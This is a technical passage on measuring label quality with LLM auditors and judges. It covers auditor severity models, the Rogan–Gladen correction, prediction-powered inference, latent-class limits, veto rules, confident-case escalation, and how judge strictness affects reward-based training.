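Even a low error rate among approved labels can leave many errors undetected. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, used the pattern of models' answers to flag test questions whose official answers looked wrong. Of the flagged questions, 81% were mislabelled or subjective, compared with 3% of the others. At those rates, a method that flagged 50 of 1,000 questions would catch about 40 with a problem and miss nearly 30 among the 950 it passed.

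Rejections are worth reading because not every false alarm is a mistake. In the maths study, one of the two authors examined 50 false alarms from Ministral 3 14B. In 41 the model was wrong, in eight it had applied a stricter but defensible standard, and in one the reference was probably wrong.

Small samples leave a lot of uncertainty. For *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026), two people checked 50 of GPT-5.4's verdicts on suspect answers in cybersecurity tests, covering all four possible verdicts. They confirmed 46 (92%), with a 95% interval of 81% to 97%. GPT-5.4 had checked only questions that an earlier filter flagged, so the review doesn't measure errors that the filter missed. In *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026), a manual review of a sample of 20, split equally between passes and failures, found that GPT-5 Pro's only errors were false alarms. A sample that small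 can't rule out a sizeable rate of false approvals.

Reviewers also need to judge independently. In *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight*, physicians read the auditor's criticism of each label along with the case, which could have anchored them. Reviewers need expertise too, because people who don't know the labelling rules may be no more reliable than the auditor. In *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026) found that their best model grader did as well as a small group of non-experts, and sometimes better. They recommend checking such graders against domain experts before using them.

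### Separating a strict auditor from difficult labels

Two auditors that check different batches may have different approval rates because one is stricter or because its batch contains weaker labels. Exam boards have the same problem with human examiners, since low marks can come from a harsh examiner or from poor essays. They can separate the two with a many-facet Rasch model. For approve-or-reject verdicts, a simple version is:

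log(P / (1 − P)) = θ − α

P is the probability that the auditor approves a label, θ is how well supported the label appears, and α is the auditor's severity. Suppose auditor A has a severity of 0 and checks labels whose support is 2, while auditor B has a severity of −1 and checks labels whose support is 1. Both approve 88% of their labels. If A checked B's batch, it would approve only 73%, so B is more lenient despite the equal approval rates.

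Estimating these numbers requires the auditors to check some of the same labels. It also requires human-labelled items to fix the zero point, because without them the model measures severity only relative to the other auditors. If every auditor approves the same plausible but wrong label, the model will treat it as well supported. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) applies the method to 17 language models and a group of human raters, who scored the same 1,600 news summaries.

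The most detailed audit of this kind is *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026), released in August. Twelve models each scored 977 practice essays for Brazil's national school-leaving exam three times, on a scale from 0 to 1,000. Sunkavalli preregistered the hypotheses and analysis methods before collecting data, although no outside body confirmed the date. The table shows four of the models.

| Model | Average difference from the human score | Correlation with the human score |
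|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +30 | 0.50 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −56 | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −147 | 0.56 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −189 | 0.53 |

The strictest and most lenient models were 219 points apart, but all twelve had correlations with the human scores between 0.47 and 0.56. Correlation depends on whether a model gives higher scores to better essays, so subtracting 100 points from every score would leave it unchanged. The human scores came from websites that correct practice essays, and the quality of those scores is uncertain, but the gap between the models doesn't depend on them. On four sets of English essays, the models' average scores spanned 15% to 33% of the scale, while two trained human raters differed by at most 1%.

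Each model's scores were fairly repeatable, and averaging several runs did not make them match the human scores. How strictly a model scored also varied with the task and the prompt. When Sunkavalli reworded the scoring guide, the order of the models from lenient to strict stayed much the same in Portuguese but changed considerably in English. Asking for each of the five sub-scores separately roughly halved a "halo" effect, in which one overall impression influences all of them. An auditor that checks several labels in one reply could have the same problem.

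Updating a model also changed its severity. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the same essays 133 points lower than Sonnet 4.5 did, while Amazon's Nova 2 Lite scored them 125 points higher than Nova Lite did. Agreement with people clearly changed in four of the five comparisons, although Sunkavalli had predicted that updates would change severity without affecting agreement.

Sunkavalli suggests rescoring a fixed set of essays on a schedule to catch such shifts. Twenty essays were enough to detect four of the five version changes at least 86% of the time, but detecting the smallest change, 19 points, took about 100. A label audit could reuse its seeded errors and known-correct labels in the same way. It would probably need more of them, because an approve-or-reject verdict carries less information than a score out of 1,000.

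### What an audit report should disclose

*Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* proposes a "Judge Card" that records the model version, the audit date, the number of reruns, and how the software enforced the output format and read the verdicts. *JudgeMoE* (2026) asks for the score range and the rule for extracting scores. Reports should also give both raw and chance-corrected agreement, as *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) recommends. For a label audit, the report should include:

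- the exact versions and settings of the annotator and auditor, and the dates of the runs
- the full auditor prompt, including worked examples, and whether the auditor saw explanations or earlier items
- how the software turned replies into verdicts, and what happened to unreadable ones
- how the company sampled the labels, and the approval rate overall and by category
- the true approval and rejection rates with their intervals, and the source of the reference labels and seeded errors
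- the approval rate under a neutral prompt, the match rate from blind relabelling, and the share of verdicts that changed on an identical rerun
- how many approvals and rejections people reviewed, what they found, and whether they could see the verdicts

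## Correcting an approval rate and choosing how strict to be

A company that has measured its auditor's true approval and rejection rates can work backwards from the approval rate to the share of correct labels. Solving the approval-rate formula for g gives:

g = (P + v− − 1) / (v+ + v− − 1)

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this estimator in 1978 to work out how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. In the support-message example, P is 0.939, v+ is 0.96 and v− is 0.25, so g = 0.189 / 0.21 = 0.90, which is the correct value.

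### How fragile the corrected figure is

The estimate depends heavily on the two rates. The table gives the corrected share for the same approval rate of 93.9%.

| | v− = 0.20 | v− = 0.25 | v− = 0.30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| v+ = 0.94 | 99% | 99% | 100% |
| v+ = 0.96 | 87% | 90% | 92% |
| v+ = 0.98 | 77% | 82% | 85% |

A five-point error in the true rejection rate moves the estimate by two or three points, but a two-point error in the true approval rate, v+, moves it by eight or nine. This is because most of the labels are correct, so v+ applies to most of the verdicts. A company that tests its auditor only on seeded errors will not measure v+, the rate that matters more here. If the company measured v+ as 0.93, the formula would give an impossible estimate of 105%.

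The denominator, v+ + v− − 1, is called Youden's J. It is 1 for a perfect auditor and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) recommends reporting J with every corrected figure, because the correction becomes unstable as J shrinks. The auditor in the example has a J of 0.21, so the formula multiplies any error in P by almost five.

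Lee and colleagues give a confidence interval that includes the uncertainty in all three measurements. Leaving out their small-sample adjustments, the standard error is:

√[P(1 − P)/n + (1 − g)²·v−(1 − v−)/m₀ + g²·v+(1 − v+)/m₁] / (v+ + v− − 1)

Here n is the number of audited labels, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of known-wrong and known-correct labels used to measure the rates. With 1,000 audited labels and 100 of each kind, the 95% margin is 18 points either way, so the company could say only that at least 72% of its labels are correct. Lee and colleagues suggest a pilot with 10 labels of each kind, followed by an uneven split. In this case their rule gives about 3.5 correct labels for each wrong one, which narrows the margin only to 16 points. A better auditor would help far more, since with a v− of 0.90 the even split would give a margin of about five points.

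People could instead check 200 of the annotator's labels at random and report the share they find correct. That gives a margin of error of about four points without any auditor. Lee and colleagues worked out when the corrected estimate beats this simpler method. If 90% of the labels are correct and the auditor's two rates are equal, both rates must exceed about 93% for the corrected estimate to win, even with unlimited model verdicts. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, where people choose the better of two chatbot answers, was good enough, though Claude Opus 4.6 came close. GPT-4.1 mini was good enough on an easier benchmark.

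Small calibration samples can make corrected results too imprecise to compare. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) corrected the results of two experimental conditions separately, with 48 calibration cases for each. The interval for the difference ran from −14.6 to +19.7 points, too wide to show which condition was better.

The formula can also mislead when it is given the wrong quantity. *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (2026) applied it to judges that picked the better of two answers, and 30 of the 35 corrected values exceeded 100%. The paper treats this as a failure of the correction, but the more likely cause is that it entered an accuracy where the formula expects an approval rate. For a judge that is 80% accurate whether the better answer comes first or second, the formula gives (0.8 + 0.8 − 1) / (0.8 + 0.8 − 1), or 100%, and a difference in accuracy between the two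 positions can push the result higher.

### When to measure the rates again

The two rates apply only to the auditor, prompt and kind of data they were measured on. Suppose the company measures them and then adds a tolerance instruction, after which the auditor approves 98% of correct labels and 85% of wrong ones. The approval rate rises to 96.7%, and correcting it with the old rates gives an estimate that 103% of the labels are correct. A new model version can also make the old rates wrong, since versions differ in strictness.

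Lee and colleagues show that the correction still works on new data if the share of correct labels changes, provided the auditor's rates stay the same. But a change of annotator can change both the share and the rates, since a better annotator's errors may be harder to catch.

Fiedler's results show that correcting two models' scores with the same rates can make a comparison worse. Mistral Large judged the two models' answers to biology questions from the test MMLU-Pro. Gemma 3 12B was actually 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but the judge's raw verdicts put Gemma 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models with one shared pair of rates put it 33.0 points behind, with an interval that excluded zero. The judge's J was 0.38 on Qwen's answers but only 0.09 on Gemma's. Measuring the rates separately for each model gave an interval from −63.5 to +52.8 points, too wide to show which model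 was more accurate.

Errors in the human labels also affect the corrected share. If people wrongly reject 2% of the correct support-message labels, the corrected share will be 88.2%, the share they would accept. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) offers a further correction, but it requires knowing the people's error rates and assumes that the auditor and the people err independently. That assumption is doubtful when both accept the same plausible but wrong label.

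### Combining many verdicts with a few human labels

Prediction-powered inference doesn't require measuring v+ and v−. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues introduced it in *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) as a way to get valid confidence intervals from a model's predictions without assuming anything about how good the model is.

Suppose a company has 10,000 labels, and people check 200 chosen at random. They find 181 correct (90.5%), while the auditor approves 190 of the same 200 (95%). The auditor's approval rate is 4.5 points too high on this sample. If it approves 93.9% of the other 9,800, the estimated share of correct labels is 93.9% minus 4.5 points, or 89.4%.

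A refinement called PPI++ lets the company decide how much to trust the auditor:

estimate = human share + λ × (approval rate on unchecked labels − approval rate on checked labels)

Setting λ = 1 gives the original method, and setting λ = 0 ignores the auditor. The best λ for the auditor in the running example is about 0.3, which gives an estimate of 90.1%.

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that in large samples the original method has a smaller variance than the Rogan–Gladen estimator, and that PPI++ can reduce the variance further. Its formulas give the following 95% margins when 90% of the labels are correct. These margins are approximate because 200 checked labels would contain only about 20 wrong ones.

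| Method | Weak auditor (v+ = 0.96, v− = 0.25) | Strong auditor (v+ = 0.96, v− = 0.90) |
|---|---|---|
| 200 human labels alone | ±4.2 points | ±4.2 points |
| Rogan–Gladen | ±15.4 points | ±3.4 points |
| Prediction-powered inference | ±4.6 points | ±3.0 points |
| PPI++ | ±4.0 points | ±2.7 points |

With the weak auditor, 9,800 extra verdicts add almost nothing. A formula in Arawjo (2026), *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, puts this in terms of human labels:

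effective human labels = m / (1 − ρ²·(1 − m/N))

Here m is the number of human labels, N is the total number of labels, and ρ is the correlation between the auditor's verdicts and people's. For the weak auditor, ρ² is 0.07, so the 200 human labels combined with its verdicts are about as informative as 215 human labels alone. For the strong auditor, ρ² is 0.60, and the equivalent is about 490. Arawjo advises aiming for at least 0.4 and discarding the auditor's verdicts if the value is below 0.2.

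Real judges can fall short of that. *Right Order, Wrong Scale* (2026) used model judges to help estimate how workers rated AI responses to tasks from their jobs. Adding the judges' predictions to the human ratings did not consistently improve precision, and it widened the intervals at every sample size tested.

The method depends on choosing the human-checked labels at random from the same data. If people check only rejections or suspicious cases, the measured gap won't apply to the rest. Arawjo also warns against using the same labels to adjust the auditor's prompt and to calculate the correction, because the auditor will then seem more accurate on those labels than it is elsewhere. He sets a minimum of 15 human labels per condition and recommends at least 30. That seems low for a label audit, since 30 labels from a good annotator contain only about three errors.

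A judge that agrees closely with people can still need correction. In one of Arawjo's simulations, a biased judge had a kappa of 0.81 with human raters, which would count as excellent in most papers. Yet about 37% of tests on its raw verdicts found a difference that didn't exist, when only 5% should have. The correction also helped with Fiedler's biology questions, where PPI++ correctly put Gemma ahead. But it estimated the lead at 14.9 points, and its interval excluded the true lead of 4.8.

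### Estimating quality from several auditors alone

Latent-class methods are meant to estimate the share of correct labels without human labels. A. P. Dawid and A. M. Skene published the best-known one in 1979. It infers the hidden true answer from the pattern of votes. With three auditors, each label gets one of eight patterns of approvals and rejections, giving seven independent frequencies. There are also seven unknowns: the share of correct labels and two rates for each auditor. The method starts from a guess at the true answers, such as the majority vote, and estimates each auditor's rates from it. It then uses those rates to weight the votes and repeats the process until the estimates settle.

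This works only if the auditors err independently once the true answer is fixed. Suppose 60 of the 100 wrong support-message labels are so plausible that all three auditors approve them. The votes on those 60 look just like the votes on correct labels, so the method counts them as correct and estimates that about 96% of all the labels are correct. This failure is realistic because language models share many errors. *CARE* (2026) shows more generally that methods that assume a single hidden cause behind the judges' scores give the judges the wrong weights when something else, such as a shared preference for long answers, also influences those scores.

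Chen, Rambachan and Tamer (2026), in *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts*, prove that the votes put no limits on the true share without the independence assumption or some outside information about error rates. Correct and wrong labels could produce exactly the same mix of votes, and then any share from 0% to 100% would fit the data, even with more models or repeated prompts.

Human-checked labels can narrow the range. If the company knows only that v+ is at least a and v− is at least b, then:

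(P + b − 1) / b ≤ g ≤ P / a

For the weak auditor, minimums of 0.90 and 0.18 give a range from 66% to 100%. For the strong auditor, whose approval rate would be 87.4%, minimums of 0.92 and 0.85 give a range from 85% to 95%. These bounds allow for any pattern of shared errors.

Treating every vote as separate evidence also makes results look too certain. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested whether ten judges reliably preferred the better of two responses, using repeated samples of 100 pairs. They found a significant preference in 79% of the samples when they counted all 1,000 votes as independent, but in 52% when they used one observation per pair.

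### Vetoes and a regression

Jain and colleagues tried two remedies on their student-feedback data. They compared each method's estimate of the share of valid comments with the human figure for the six models whose comments people had labelled. The worst single judge was off by up to 17.6 percentage points. A majority vote of all 14 judges was off by up to 14.8 points, or 4.8 after the researchers repaired many of the malformed replies.

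The researchers' minority veto rejects a comment if at least four of the 14 judges reject it. This cut the largest error to 2.8 points after the repairs. They needed the human labels to find that four was the best number, and the result may overstate how well the rule works because they chose the number on the same data.

The veto is also still lenient. It approved 95.5% of the valid comments and rejected 30.9% of the invalid ones. At those rates, wrong approvals and wrong rejections cancel out when about 94% of the comments are valid, and the approval rate then equals the true share. Five of the six models had between 92.8% and 95.4% valid comments, so the approval rate was a good estimate for them. For a model with 70% valid comments, the approval rate would be about 88%.

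The regression applies the approval-rate formula to every pairing of a judge with a model that wrote comments. It uses the 196 approval rates from 14 judges and 14 models to estimate 42 unknowns: each model's share of valid comments and each judge's two rates. It looks for values that reproduce the approval rates and stay close to the figures people measured. Without human labels, its estimates were off by up to 15.8 points. With one model's comments labelled, it matched the best veto, and with five labelled, its error on the sixth averaged 1.2 points.

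That 1.2 isn't directly comparable with the veto's 2.8, which is the largest of six errors, although Jain and colleagues report that even the regression's worst case beat the best veto. The test was also fairly easy, since guessing that each model matched the average of the other five would have been off by 2.3 points on average without using any judges.

The regression assumes that a judge's rates are the same for every model it checks, but the veto's results cast doubt on this. Only 86.5% of the comments from GPT-4, one of the six models, were valid. At the veto's overall rates, the estimate for GPT-4 would be more than five points too high. The largest reported error was 2.8 points, so the panel's rates on GPT-4's comments were probably different. The method also needs people to label all the comments from at least one model, about 1,000 in this study.

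### Sending uncertain cases to people

An auditor can also decide only the cases it is confident about and leave the rest undecided. *Trust or Escalate*, a 2025 conference submission, does this with a guarantee. A cheap model judges first, and a stronger one takes over if the cheap one isn't confident. If no model is confident, the system gives no verdict. In a label audit, those cases would go to people.

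The user picks a target, such as 90% agreement with the majority of human annotators, and an accepted risk of missing it, such as 10%. The method then tries confidence thresholds on a set of human-labelled cases, starting near 1 and moving down. At each threshold it calculates how high the true rate of disagreement could plausibly be, and it stops before that rate exceeds the 10% the target allows. A threshold with 100 confident verdicts would pass if people disagreed with 5 of them but fail if they disagreed with 6. The guarantee holds for new cases that resemble the labelled ones.

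A stricter agreement target lowers coverage, the share of cases on which the system gives a verdict. When models from 2023 and 2024 compared summaries, the system gave a verdict on 96.0% of cases at a target of 70% agreement, 77.9% at 80%, 55.7% at 90% and 28.9% at 95%. At the 90% target, people would have to judge the remaining 44% of cases.

Label audits need a different target, because an auditor that approves everything would meet this one whenever 90% of the labels are correct. A company could apply the procedure only to approvals and require, for example, that no more than 2% of confident approvals be wrong. To show this, people would have to check at least 114 approvals, even if none were wrong.

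### Matching strictness to the use

If the company only wants to estimate quality, leniency does little harm, because the correction removes the bias it causes. The auditor's usefulness then depends on how strongly its verdicts correlate with people's. In the earlier example with two bell curves, ρ² is 0.17 at the lenient threshold, 0.13 at the middle one and 0.05 at the strict one. The lenient auditor is therefore the most useful for prediction-powered inference, by a small margin, even though it approves 60% of the wrong labels.

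Filtering training data is different, because each false approval puts a wrong label into the data. In the same example, the lenient threshold keeps 924 of 1,000 labels, 60 of them wrong, while the strict one keeps 365, 4 of them wrong. A company with plenty of messages can accept losing good labels, but only if the rejections don't eliminate particular categories.

Yue and Vance show how much damage uneven rejections can do when a judge's verdicts serve as rewards. In 814 training runs, they taught two small models to answer factual questions or say "I don't know". The reward was 1 for an accepted answer, 0.5 for "I don't know" and 0 for a rejected answer. The table shows Llama 3.1 8B's results with different graders. The score is out of 100 and is based on the true answers. The last column covers former states, such as Yugoslavia, whose capitals the model knew before training.

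| Grader | Score on new questions | Known capitals it now refuses to name |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 80.7 | – |
| Answer key | 83.7 | 2% |
| Qwen3.5 9B, normal threshold | 81.7 | 0% |
| Qwen3.5 9B, accepting 50% of answers | 74.3 | 88% |
| Qwen3.5 9B, accepting 35% of answers | 69.0 | 98% |

The training questions included only 12 former-state capitals that Llama answered correctly, and the strictest judge rejected 11 of them. To check that these few verdicts caused the refusals, Yue and Vance copied a more lenient set of verdicts and changed only those 12 by hand. Llama refused 5% of the capitals on new questions after training with all 12 accepted, and 90% after training with all 12 rejected. It hadn't lost the answers, since the model trained with the strictest judge still got 94% of the refused capitals right when the researchers blocked the words "I don't know". The loss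 of this category didn't show in the model's overall accuracy or refusal rate. A majority vote of five judges caused the same loss because the judges tended to reject the same correct answers.

False approvals were mostly limited to the questions used in training. On those questions, a judge rewarded its own student's wrong answers 34 points more often than other judges did, but on new questions the gap was only 3 points. Leniency still did harm, because the student never learned when to decline to answer. Llama gave 18 wrong answers per 100 new questions after training with the lenient judge, compared with 11 after training on the answer key.

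For rewards of this kind, a judge that is too strict about one category can therefore do more harm than one that is somewhat too lenient. Yue and Vance recommend testing the judge before training by having it score answers that are probably right and counting its rejections by category. They also found that a model could be trained without a judge. Rewarding it for the answer that most of its own earlier attempts agreed on came within 0.2 points, on average, of using the answer key, though choosing how much agreement to require took some labelled data.

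False approvals may still do harm in label audits. The false approvals that stayed local followed no pattern that a model could apply to new questions, but a judge's preference for long answers did spread. An auditor that approves "billing problem" whenever a message mentions a charge also makes a patterned error, and a classifier trained on those labels would probably learn it. Yue and Vance tested short factual answers and models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, so the balance between the two kinds of error could differ for labels.
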